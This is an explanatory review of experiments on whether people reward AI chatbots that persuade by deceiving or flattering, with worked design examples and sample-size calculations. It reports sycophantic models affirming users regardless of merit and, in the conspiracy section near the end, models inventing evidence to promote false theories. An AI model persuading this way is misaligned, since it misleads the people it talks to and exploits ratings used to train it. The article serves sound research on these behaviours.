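# Do people reward deceptive or flattering AI persuasion? Experimental designs and the behaviour of raters

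## What it means to reward deceptive or flattering persuasion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, intends or does by communicating with them. Chatbots that run on large language models (AI systems that produce text) can do this, and researchers usually test it by having a participant state an opinion, discuss it with a chatbot for a few minutes, and state it again. Some researchers also ask whether people reward a chatbot that persuades by deceiving or flattering them. A reward is any response that favours the persuader, such as a high rating, more trust, a return visit, or a vote for its answer over a rival's. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief through statements or omissions that the persuader has reason to know are misleading.

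A hypothetical town has to decide whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and two chatbots argue for the change. One cites the bus company's actual fuel bills. The other cites a made-up hospital study in which asthma admissions halved after a neighbouring town switched. A resident talks to both, gives the accurate chatbot four stars and the one that made up the study five, and ends up more in favour of electric buses than she was before.

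She doesn't know that there was a lie, so her rating doesn't establish that she rewarded it. She may have given the fifth star for a vivid story. Her ratings also don't show which chatbot changed her mind, or whether either will affect her vote when the bus budget comes up.

Her response matters for two reasons. She may base her vote on a study that nobody carried out. Developers also use people's ratings to train models, so whatever earned the fifth star can become more common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes this loop for flattery, in which people trust a chatbot more when it affirms them, and their positive feedback then trains it to affirm them more. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is fairly relaxed about the voters. He points out that the best evidence comes from people whom researchers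 pay to talk to a chatbot, and that in ordinary life getting anyone's attention is the hard part. That seems a fair objection about elections, but it has less force for training, because a person who scores an answer has normally already read it.

### Being moved, approving and acting

The example contains three outcomes that studies often merge. *Being moved* is belief change, measured as the difference between a person's stated belief before and after the persuasion, often on a scale from 0 to 100. *Approving* covers ratings, trust and choosing the same chatbot again. *Acting* is what the person does afterwards, such as sharing a claim, paying money or voting.

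A single experiment can separate them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked with a model for at least five turns, and rated the belief again. They then decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money, and only afterwards answered questions about their impression of the model. A comparison group turned over information cards that were also one-sided.

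Persuasion can be measured in more than one way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions with two possible answers and recorded both how much their confidence shifted and whether they switched to the adviser's answer. Someone whose confidence drops from 90% to 60% has been influenced considerably but hasn't changed her answer. Asking people how much a chatbot influenced them is a poor substitute for either measure. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants felt about equally influenced by messages in a highly confident and a moderately confident tone, but only the moderate tone made them significantly more likely to switch sides.

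People can approve of an AI less even when its persuasion does some good. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked politics with a chatbot that took on the identity of their own political group or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Conversations that defied expectations, such as disagreement from a chatbot on the participant's own side, reduced polarization but left people with less trust in AI than agreement from their own side did. A developer who looked only at the trust scores would have picked the agreeable version.

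Whether people act on persuasion is harder to measure. In the best attempt so far, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a conversation on a neutral topic. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. Filling the conversation with information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy, but was less effective at collecting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05, which is almost no relation.

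Fifteen data points are weak evidence for or against a correlation. In the second experiment, all eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. So the finding does not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. The difference in who responded is more informative. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only opinions would largely miss the effect on existing supporters.

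### Fooled or condoning

People who approve of a deceiver have been *fooled* if they don't know about the deception, and are *condoning* it if they do. Better information would help people who are being fooled, but it would not stop people from condoning deception.

An experiment that hides the lie until the end can only detect whether people were fooled. Jones and colleagues had each participant hold five conversations in a row with an AI adviser about puzzles in subjects such as physics, logic and probability. In some conditions, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time. When participants saw the correct answer after each round, they came to follow the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. When they did not see it, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People relied on the always-wrong adviser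 less once they could see its errors, as one would expect if they had been fooled. But hardly anyone has a motive to condone a wrong answer to a physics puzzle, so the result doesn't show whether the same people would forgive a lie for a cause they support.

To detect condoning, the experimenter has to reveal the deception before asking for the rating. A vignette, a short written scenario whose versions differ in one or more chosen features, does this easily because it shows the reader both the claim and the truth. In *AI-washing* (2025), a business ethics study, participants judged a firm that either claimed or denied using AI, and that either did or did not use it. They felt more betrayed by a firm that concealed its AI use (an average of 5.51) than by one that truthfully reported having none (4.37). A firm that falsely claimed to use AI scored 5.20, barely above one that truthfully said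 it did (5.06). This small gap may reflect attitudes to AI in business more than tolerance for lying, since participants already felt more betrayed by the firm that honestly reported using AI than by the one that honestly reported having none.

A live conversation needs an extra step. After everyone has finished talking to the bus chatbot, the experimenter tells a randomly chosen half that the hospital study it cited does not exist, and then asks for the star ratings. If that half still gives five stars, they are condoning the deception. The experimenter also has to check that people believed the disclosure, as research on labels has done. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human believed it, and the labels still had no significant effect on attitudes, judgements of accuracy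 or willingness to share. That null result is informative because so many participants believed the labels. But learning that a machine wrote an argument is a much milder discovery than learning that its evidence is fake. Disclosure can also create a demand effect, in which participants guess that the researcher expects indignation and supply it.

People can reward flattery without being fooled by it or condoning it. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, cite studies in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their evaluation of the system even when they recognised the praise as insincere. These people may have rated the system higher because they felt better, without approving of the flattery. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them whether the praise was acceptable as well as how they rated the system.

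### Three things called flattery

Flattery can mean agreeing with someone's opinion, praising the person, or praising a group the person belongs to. AI researchers call much of this *sycophancy*, a system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user regardless of merit.

Agreement is easiest to define when the question has a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. If the user's claim is *c*, the model's response is *y* and the correct answer is *y\**, then sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* and *c* ≠ *y\**. Questions of taste or politics have no *y\**, so researchers have to choose a baseline, and their choice affects the result. If a study compares an agreeing chatbot only with a challenging one, a higher rating for the agreeing one could mean that people enjoyed the agreement or that the challenge irritated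 them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing the agreeing chatbot with a neutral one in every study, adding a challenging one in two of them, and giving all versions the same instructions on tone.

Praise is a judgement of the user or the user's work, and it can accompany disagreement, as when a chatbot calls an argument brilliant and then rejects its conclusion. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) separate praise for the person ("You are brilliant"), for the process ("You worked hard on this") and for the outcome ("That is a strong argument"). They count praise as sycophantic only where it exceeds what the situation warrants. For each kind, the excess is *X* = max(0, *P* − *W*), where *P* is the praise in the response and *W* is the amount justified by the quality of the contribution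 and the user's expected ability. For example, congratulating someone on adding 5 and 5 is excessive if they are a mathematics professor but not if they are a small child. In the four models tested, most of the excess was praise of outcomes, so an experimenter who looked only for praise of the person would miss most of it.

A chatbot can sound warm and accommodating while it argues for a view that the user rejects, so *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) distinguishes the chatbot's position from its agreeable demeanour. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the argument or the demeanour changed the user's mind.

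In-group flattery, which is praise of a group the listener belongs to, such as a party, nation or profession, has a longer history in politics than in AI research. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, had 63 Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate in a student election. In one version, he also said that he had "always valued the students of this department". Students of the flattered department thought better of him than did students who read the speech without the compliment. However, the measure averaged six judgements of his character and competence with a question about voting for him, so it doesn't separate approval from voting intention.

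There is some reason to distinguish even between kinds of approving judgement. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon's meta-analysis of research on ingratiation between people, found a small positive effect on performance ratings and a significantly stronger one on liking. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the listener was the strategy most closely associated with success among the persuaders they studied. This is a correlation within conversations, and it may arise because persuaders compliment people who are already starting to agree.

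### Which side should persuade more

Now suppose the two chatbots disagree, and one argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) explain the reasoning behind three rival predictions and test them on conspiracy theories.

One view is that arguments for true claims persuade more people than arguments for false ones, a difference called the truth advantage. People are less gullible than many assume and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. Once machines make arguments easy to produce, the quality of the available evidence should determine which side is more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people whom an AI had talked out of conspiracy beliefs overwhelmingly credited its facts, evidence and logic. This supports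 the view only weakly, since someone who has just heard about an invented hospital study would presumably credit the facts too.

That worry implies that advisers should be equally persuasive whether they argue for correct or incorrect answers. Listeners cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation, so a statement only needs to look like a fact, and confident, detailed rhetoric works as well for a wrong answer as for a right one. Jones and colleagues' results were closer to this prediction than to an advantage for correct answers. Advisers did better when arguing for correct answers only if the participant was already very confident in an answer, perhaps because such participants had some knowledge to test the argument against.

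The remaining prediction is that dishonest advocates will be more persuasive, because they can use all the real evidence an honest advocate has and also invent the statistic that would persuade a particular listener.

These predictions could both be correct because they rest on different comparisons. The case for truth is about the conclusion, since true claims come with better supporting material. The case for falsehood is about the method, since an advocate who is allowed to invent things gains options and loses none. Lying might help an advocate on either side, while the advocate of the true claim still does better overall. An experiment that compares an honest chatbot arguing for a true claim with a lying chatbot arguing for a false one cannot separate the effect of the conclusion from the effect of the method. The two bus chatbots argue for the same conclusion, so comparing them isolates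 the effect of the method.

### The vocabulary of the experiments

*Random assignment* means that each participant is given a version by chance. If residents could pick their own bus chatbot, those who already distrust the council might mostly choose the same one, and its ratings would reflect their distrust.

A *between-person comparison* gives each chatbot a different group of residents and compares the groups. In a *within-person comparison*, each resident talks to both chatbots, as in the opening example. This keeps differences between generous and stingy raters from affecting the comparison, but the first conversation can influence the second, so researchers vary the order.

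A *confound* is a second difference between the conditions that could also explain the result. If the inventive chatbot also writes twice as much, nobody can tell whether residents rewarded the invention or the length. In studies of deception, the confound to watch for is the chatbot's agreement with the participant. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, for instance, participants chose theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot that promoted the theory also affirmed their judgement.

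*Preregistration* means publishing the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Jones and colleagues preregistered eight predictions for their first experiment. One was a truth advantage, which they could not quietly drop when the support for it turned out to be patchy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations* reports that trust fell after unexpected political conversations, but this outcome was not preregistered, so it is better treated as a possible effect for later studies to test.

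A *standardised effect size* expresses a difference relative to how much people's scores vary, so that studies using different scales can be compared. The usual version, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. In *AI-washing*, betrayal scores differed by 1.14 points between the firm that hid its AI use and the firm that really used none, and *d* was 0.85, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. But *d* also depends on who took part. The same 1.14-point difference would give a larger *d* in a group of very similar students than in a mixed group of townspeople.

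## Experiments with written scenarios and fixed messages

An experimenter who writes the messages in advance knows exactly what every participant reads. She can compare the two bus arguments, check each claim, and trim them to the same length so that only the evidence differs. She has much less control over a live chatbot, which composes new text for each participant. An instruction to lie may also make it wordier, more confident or quicker to change the subject.

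Fixed text leaves out most of what happens in a conversation. A resident who doubts the hospital study can't ask which hospital it was, so the experiment can't show whether a deceptive chatbot would have overcome the doubt or exposed its deception. A nurse and a bus driver also read the same message. In many scenario experiments, people judge a situation they have only imagined, which may matter less to them than their own affairs.

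### Reasons for a false verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used fixed text to test whether people believe a false verdict more when an AI gives reasons for it. Each of 589 Americans read 20 news headlines, some true and some false, and rated them from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false", while the other saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation. Everyone received honest feedback on some headlines and deceptive feedback on others.

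The explanations came from GPT-3, a far weaker model than those in use today. For 40 headlines, the researchers had it complete the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" several times. They ranked the results by relevance and lack of repetition, checked the top-ranked ones by hand, and kept 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. Participants therefore read GPT-3's best output, as they might if a propagandist had selected it. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

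Adding up the coefficients in the published regression gives the average belief after each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the label. Compared with an honest label, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding the deceptive explanation shifted each by a further 0.25 points in the same direction. People who saw only deceptive labels still believed the true headlines slightly more than the false ones, but with deceptive explanations they believed the false ones slightly more.

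Another 610 people judged trivia statements in the same way. Deceptive labels misled them too, but unlike with headlines, adding explanations had no significant extra effect. Perhaps a label alone is enough to persuade people when they have little idea of the answer. An experiment that used only headlines or only trivia would have given a misleading picture of what explanations do.

Danry and colleagues also concluded that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, but this conclusion is much less secure. In an analysis they had not preregistered, they found that the absolute size of people's revisions was 0.29 to 0.40 points larger after deceptive explanations. But people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it. Someone who rates a false headline 2 out of 5 can lower her rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but could raise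 it by three after a deceptive one. The deceptive explanations also always supported the wrong verdict, so the comparison does not separate the effect of deception from the effect of the verdict being argued for.

Deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when they were logically invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the label. Suppose an invented headline claims that electric buses cost more to run than diesel ones. The explanation "This is true because they cost twice as much per mile" is valid even if the figure is made up, whereas "This is true because their batteries are expensive" is invalid because the buses could have expensive batteries and still have low running costs.

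The direction of this effect is plausible, but I would not put much weight on its size, for two reasons. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and some headlines may be harder to believe. The paper also describes an analysis restricted to people who saw explanations, but the accompanying table includes all 11,780 judgements.

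After a deceptive explanation, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic tended to believe it slightly more than others did. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people reward deceptive AI. Participants rated their trust in the AI only at the end, after everyone had received both honest and deceptive feedback, so the effects of the two kinds on trust can't be separated. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give each group only one kind of feedback or ask for a rating after every message.

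### Affirmation in imagined and real conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* measures whether people reward sycophantic AI, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the two that used written scenarios, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, over issues such as household chores and family relations. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o model had taken the person's side.

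Half of the participants read GPT-4o's affirming reply, and the others read a reply telling them they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had written the second reply in its usual style, using human commenters' arguments. All participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, and judged the adviser. The first scenario experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

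In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They checked that the affirming version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

The table shows the effect of affirmation compared with disapproval. The scale runs from 0 to 7 for trust and from 1 to 7 for everything else. Performance trust is the belief that the adviser is capable, and moral trust is the belief that it has integrity.

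| Outcome | Scenario, varied tone | Scenario, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

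Affirmation influenced people, and they tended to reward it. Every effect was smaller when they discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they could weigh the chatbot's opinion against their memories of the dispute. But the live chat also dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts, whereas the scenarios were ones in which a crowd had already found fault. And the researchers turned away 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited because those people could not recall a conflict very similar to one of the examples. So the table shows that the results were not limited to role-play, but not how much of the difference comes from imagining a situation rather than living it.

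The second scenario experiment shows that people can rate a reply more highly without being more influenced by it. When participants believed that a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and gave its author 1.09 points more moral trust. Yet the reply had no more effect on their judgement of the dispute than the same words with an AI label. A warm, chatty style did not change people's views of the dispute either, although affirmation increased moral trust less in that style.

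The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and described the disapproving one this way about as often. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research suggests that users could not tell when the AI was being overly agreeable, partly because it expressed its approval in neutral, academic language. In one example, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". This evidence is suggestive, but a more direct test would ask people whether the adviser would have agreed with them whatever they had done.

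In the second scenario experiment, participants who saw the adviser as more objective also responded more strongly to affirmation. But the researchers did not assign people to see it as objective, and people may call an adviser objective because they like what it told them. The correlation therefore cannot establish that seeming objective makes flattery more effective.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply. When the researchers tried to write one, people often took it as approval. The 0.64-point gain in rated quality may therefore partly reflect people's dislike of being criticised. Even the fixed messages differed in more than their verdicts. The affirming ones were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, although experimenters can match fixed messages on such features.

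*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' response to a letter in *Science*, accepts that the right human standard for judging whether a reply is too agreeable depends on the role people expect an AI to play. The researchers had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, and a close friend might have been kinder or blunter. The choice of standard affects the claim that chatbots affirm people too much, but not the comparison between the two replies, which the experimenters assigned at random.

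### Approving of a known liar

Neither set of experiments can show whether people condone the deception or the built-in bias, because participants learned about it only after giving their answers, if at all. The best-developed scenarios for testing this concern human politicians.

In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) try to explain how voters can see a politician as authentic while knowing that he lies. They distinguish lies about private facts, such as a denial of an affair, from *common-knowledge lies*, which everyone can see are false. A politician who denies an affair hopes to get away with it and implicitly accepts that the truth matters, while one who tells an obvious lie openly breaks the rule against lying. They argue that voters who think the political establishment has betrayed them may take the obvious lie as a protest on their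 behalf. The more it disgusts the establishment, the harder it is for the politician to regain its acceptance, and the more committed to his voters he appears.

They tested this with an invented student election in which the main issue was a campus ban on alcohol. Participants ranked some paintings and were then told they had one of two "personality types", which the researchers had actually assigned at random. Each candidate also had one of these types, so every participant had a candidate on their own side without the experiment relying on real party loyalty.

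The researchers also varied the fairness of the system and the behaviour of the candidate who opposed the ban. Some participants read that the system was fair, and others had reason to think it was not. In the unfair version of the first experiment (424 participants), an incumbent benefited from his connections and ignored a student's request for help. In the unfair version of the second (400 participants), the college administration appeared to favour newcomers over an established group. The candidate either criticised the research behind the ban truthfully or told obvious lies and made a misogynistic remark.

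Participants who shared the lying candidate's type saw him as authentic only when the system's legitimacy was in doubt, and participants in the other group never did. Scientific American reported that in the first experiment, both women and men in the aggrieved group rated him as more authentic than the honest version of the same candidate.

This is evidence that people can reward a lie they recognise, but the liar was also a misogynist, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of lying from the appeal of offending people. That was reasonable for Hahl and colleagues, whose theory concerns the combination. A study of deception alone would need two more versions of the candidate, one who lies politely and one who offends while telling the truth. Authenticity is also only one kind of approval, since somebody could find a candidate authentic without wanting him to win.

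*Who sees which political falsehoods as more acceptable and why* (2023) reports broadly similar results for real parties, from five studies in which Americans responded to media reports of politicians' falsehoods. Republicans and Democrats alike found their own side's falsehoods more acceptable. They were most forgiving when a falsehood advanced the party's policies, and less so when it concerned the politician's past or was meant to keep eligible people from voting. Participants also took policy falsehoods as a sign of what the researchers call partisan trustworthiness, the belief that a politician can be trusted by their own side and not by the other.

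*When facts don't matter* (Kim, 2024) describes surveys of more than 3,900 American voters between 2018 and 2023. Many voters recognised that their party's claims lacked objective evidence but still responded positively if they thought the claims expressed a deeper truth.

PsyPost's *Right-wing individuals are more tolerant of the spreading of misinformation by politicians* describes an experiment in which people rated the ethics and honesty of a hypothetical politician who lied outright, left out important facts, or misled people with true statements. People who scored higher on a measure of right-wing authoritarianism were more tolerant of all three, but according to the article, this doesn't mean they approved. Being more tolerant of a lie is also not quite the same as rewarding it. Reward would mean that the liar did better than an honest politician, as he did in the student election.

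These results may not carry over to AI. Hahl and colleagues' explanation depends on a liar who sacrifices his respectability for his followers, and a chatbot has no respectability to lose. Partisan trustworthiness seems more likely to carry over, since people could well come to see a particular chatbot as on their side. An experimenter could test this by attributing the same exposed falsehood to a candidate in one version of a scenario and to the candidate's chatbot in another.

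### A two-by-two design

A lie and a compliment to the listener's group may work better together than separately. To test this, an experimenter needs messages with both, with only the lie, with only the compliment, and with neither. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Residents of the town with the diesel buses read one of four short messages in favour of electric ones. The honest messages cite the real fuel bills, and the deceptive ones cite the hospital study that doesn't exist. Two of the messages also include the sentence "People in this town have always looked after one another." The other two instead include a neutral sentence of the same length about the date of the council vote. All four messages have the same conclusion, number of claims and length, and the experimenter would also need to make them equally well written. Each resident then rates the message from 0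 to 100.

| | Honest | Deceptive | Effect of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| In-group praise | 56 | 66 | +10 |
| **Effect of praise** | +6 | +12 | |

The average effect of deception is (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points, and the average effect of praise is (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points. The *interaction* is how much the effect of one changes when the other is present. Deception adds 10 points with praise and 4 without, so the interaction is 10 − 4 = 6. The praise effects give the same answer, 12 − 6 = 6.

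If there were no interaction, the deceptive message with praise would score 50 + 4 + 6 = 60. It scores 66, so deception adds six more points when the message also praises the reader's town. An experiment that compared only this message with the honest message without praise would find a 16-point difference but could not separate the effects of deception, praise and their interaction.

### How many readers it needs

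Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the experimenter uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero.

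Each effect in the table is a weighted sum of the four averages. If *n* people read each message, the standard error of such a sum is 25 × √(*W*/*n*), where *W* is the sum of the squared weights. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2.80² × 25² × *W* / effect² = 4,900 × *W* / effect²

For the average effect of deception, the two deceptive messages have weights of ½ each and the two honest ones −½ each, so *W* = 4 × ¼ = 1. The experimenter needs 4,900 / 7² = 100 people per message, or 400 in total.

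The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its weights are 1 and −1, and *W* = 4. She needs 4,900 × 4 / 6² ≈ 545 people per message, or 2,180 altogether. Although the interaction is only slightly smaller than the deception effect, it takes more than five times as many people to detect, mainly because its estimate has four times as much random variation.

With only 100 people per message, the experiment would have about a 22% chance of detecting the interaction. It would usually show clear effects of deception and praise but no significant evidence that they reinforce each other, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two effects are independent.

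Measuring opinions beforehand can reduce the number of participants needed when the outcome is belief change. If people's opinions before and after the message have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier opinion removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² = 0.49), and about 278 people per message would be enough to detect the interaction. This doesn't help much with ratings of the message itself, since nobody can rate a message before reading it.

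By this standard, the samples in the student elections were small. Hahl and colleagues aimed for 50 people in each of eight versions, and they worried that a much larger sample might make trivial differences statistically significant. But a larger sample also estimates an effect more precisely, so readers can judge whether it is trivial. With 53 people per version, a comparison between two versions has 80% power only if the true difference is at least 0.54 standard deviations. Significant results from samples of this size also tend to overstate the effect, because only large estimates reach significance.

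The preprint of the sycophancy experiments gives a target of 800 participants to detect a *d* of 0.1, but two groups of 400 have 80% power for a *d* of about 0.2. The discrepancy did not matter much because the effects were large enough to detect.

### Checking what readers noticed

A *manipulation check* tests whether participants perceived the difference the experimenter intended. If nobody notices that the bus message praises the town, a null result isn't evidence that flattery has no effect. The experimenter can ask how complimentary the message was about local people, and the two messages with praise should score higher. She should ask this after the main ratings, because the question draws attention to the praise.

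Checking deception is harder, because readers who have been fooled will not report having noticed a lie, and asking whether they suspected one may make them suspicious of everything that follows. The experimenter can instead check the messages. Fact-checkers can confirm which claims are false, as Danry and colleagues did for their explanations after instruction from a professional. A separate group of readers can rate how plausible the claims seem. If they find the hospital study much more exciting than the fuel bills, a higher rating for the deceptive message may reflect better material, which an honest writer could sometimes supply too.

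An *attention check* instead tests whether people read the text. In the student elections, 79 of the 824 participants got at least one such question wrong. Hahl and colleagues corrected them, kept them in the main analysis, and found that leaving them out did not change the results. This is safer than dropping people who fail a check that comes after the message. If the deceptive message is duller than the honest one, more of its readers will stop paying attention, and removing them leaves groups that are no longer comparable.

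### More than one topic

A single pair of bus messages can only show how people respond to one invented hospital study, which might be an unusually convincing lie. Recruiting more residents would make the estimate for that lie more precise but would not show how people respond to other lies.

Suppose that deception adds 7 points on average across all suitable topics, but that this effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 5. An experiment with four topics has a standard error of 5 / √4 = 2.5 points from the choice of topics alone, however many people take part. With 25 topics, that error falls to 1 point. The experimenter would therefore do better to add topics, such as school meals, parking charges and library hours, than to spend her whole budget on collecting more opinions about buses.

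The studies above differ in how many scenarios or messages they tested. Danry and colleagues used 28 headlines, and their standard errors account for the similarity between judgements of the same headline. The sycophancy experiments used four scenarios with four replies each. The researchers adjusted for average differences between the scenarios and found that the effects held across them, but four is a small sample of the disputes people have. Each student election involved only one issue and one liar.

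Using several wordings per topic also helps. If the experimenter writes three versions of the compliment, she can see whether readers respond to praise of their town or just to one well-written sentence. She can give each person a different topic in each condition, so that people judge several messages without reading the same argument twice.

### Telling half of the readers

The disclosure step from the bus chatbot example can become a third factor in this design. Before rating the message, a random half of the participants see a note about its evidence. The note says that the hospital study does not exist if the message is deceptive, or that the fuel bills are real if it is honest. Without the notes on honest messages, the experimenter could not separate the effect of learning about a lie from the effect of seeing any fact-check.

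Readers who believe the note are condoning the lie if they still rate the deceptive messages 7 points above the honest ones, and punishing it if they rate them lower. The experimenter should measure their opinion of the buses separately, since people may give a lower rating to a message they know is a lie and still keep the belief it gave them.

The experiment now has eight versions. A test for the complete disappearance of a 7-point lead, averaged over the messages with and without praise, gives each version a weight of ½ or −½, so *W* = 2. Detecting that change requires 4,900 × 2 / 7² = 200 people per version, or 1,600 altogether.

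Testing whether praise makes people more forgiving of a lie they know about needs a much larger sample. The experimenter must compare the interaction between praise and deception among people who saw the note with the same interaction among those who did not. All eight weights are then 1 or −1, so *W* = 8. To detect a 6-point difference, she needs about 1,089 people per version, or 8,712 in total. If she can recruit only 2,000, she would do better to leave out the praise. Four versions with 500 people each would give her 80% power to detect a change of about 6 points in the deceptive message's lead.

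## Conversations in which the AI argues for the true or the false side

Unlike a fixed message, a live chatbot has to respond to questions. If a resident asks which hospital carried out a made-up asthma study, the chatbot has to admit that there was no study, change the subject or invent a hospital. Such questions might give the truth an advantage that experiments with fixed messages would miss.

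To measure whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the true side, researchers randomly assign each person an AI system that argues for or against a claim, and compare how far the two groups' beliefs move in the assigned direction. Suppose the claim is false, and belief in it rises from 50 to 60 out of 100 in the group that hears the case for it and falls from 50 to 38 in the group that hears the case against it. The AI has moved people 10 points towards the falsehood and 12 towards the truth, so the truth advantage is 2 points.

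That calculation assumes that nobody's rating would have changed without the argument. If just thinking about the claim lowers belief by 1 point, the real effect is 11 points in each direction and the truth advantage disappears. A third group that discusses something unrelated would show any such change.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues used this design in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They left out the third group because similar earlier experiments had found almost no drift. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against believing it. An AI system condensed the theory into one sentence, and only people who rated this sentence between 25 and 75 continued to the conversation. Firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways besides their belief, so if the AI had debunked theories to believers and promoted them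 to sceptics, the experiments could not have separated those differences from the effect of the argument. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The experimenters told the AI to make the most compelling case it could for its assigned side and, in every experiment but the third, allowed it to invent evidence for either side. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these effects runs from 4.0 points in favour of the falsehood to 1.0 in favour of the truth, so any average truth advantage in this setting was very small.

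The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table omits one of them, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. The last column gives the share of each model's checkable supporting claims that an AI fact-checker rated as false.

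| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, neither promoting nor debunking the theories was consistently more effective. Claude and Grok were somewhat better at promoting them, and Gemini was better at debunking them. All three changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, but they also wrote about twice as much.

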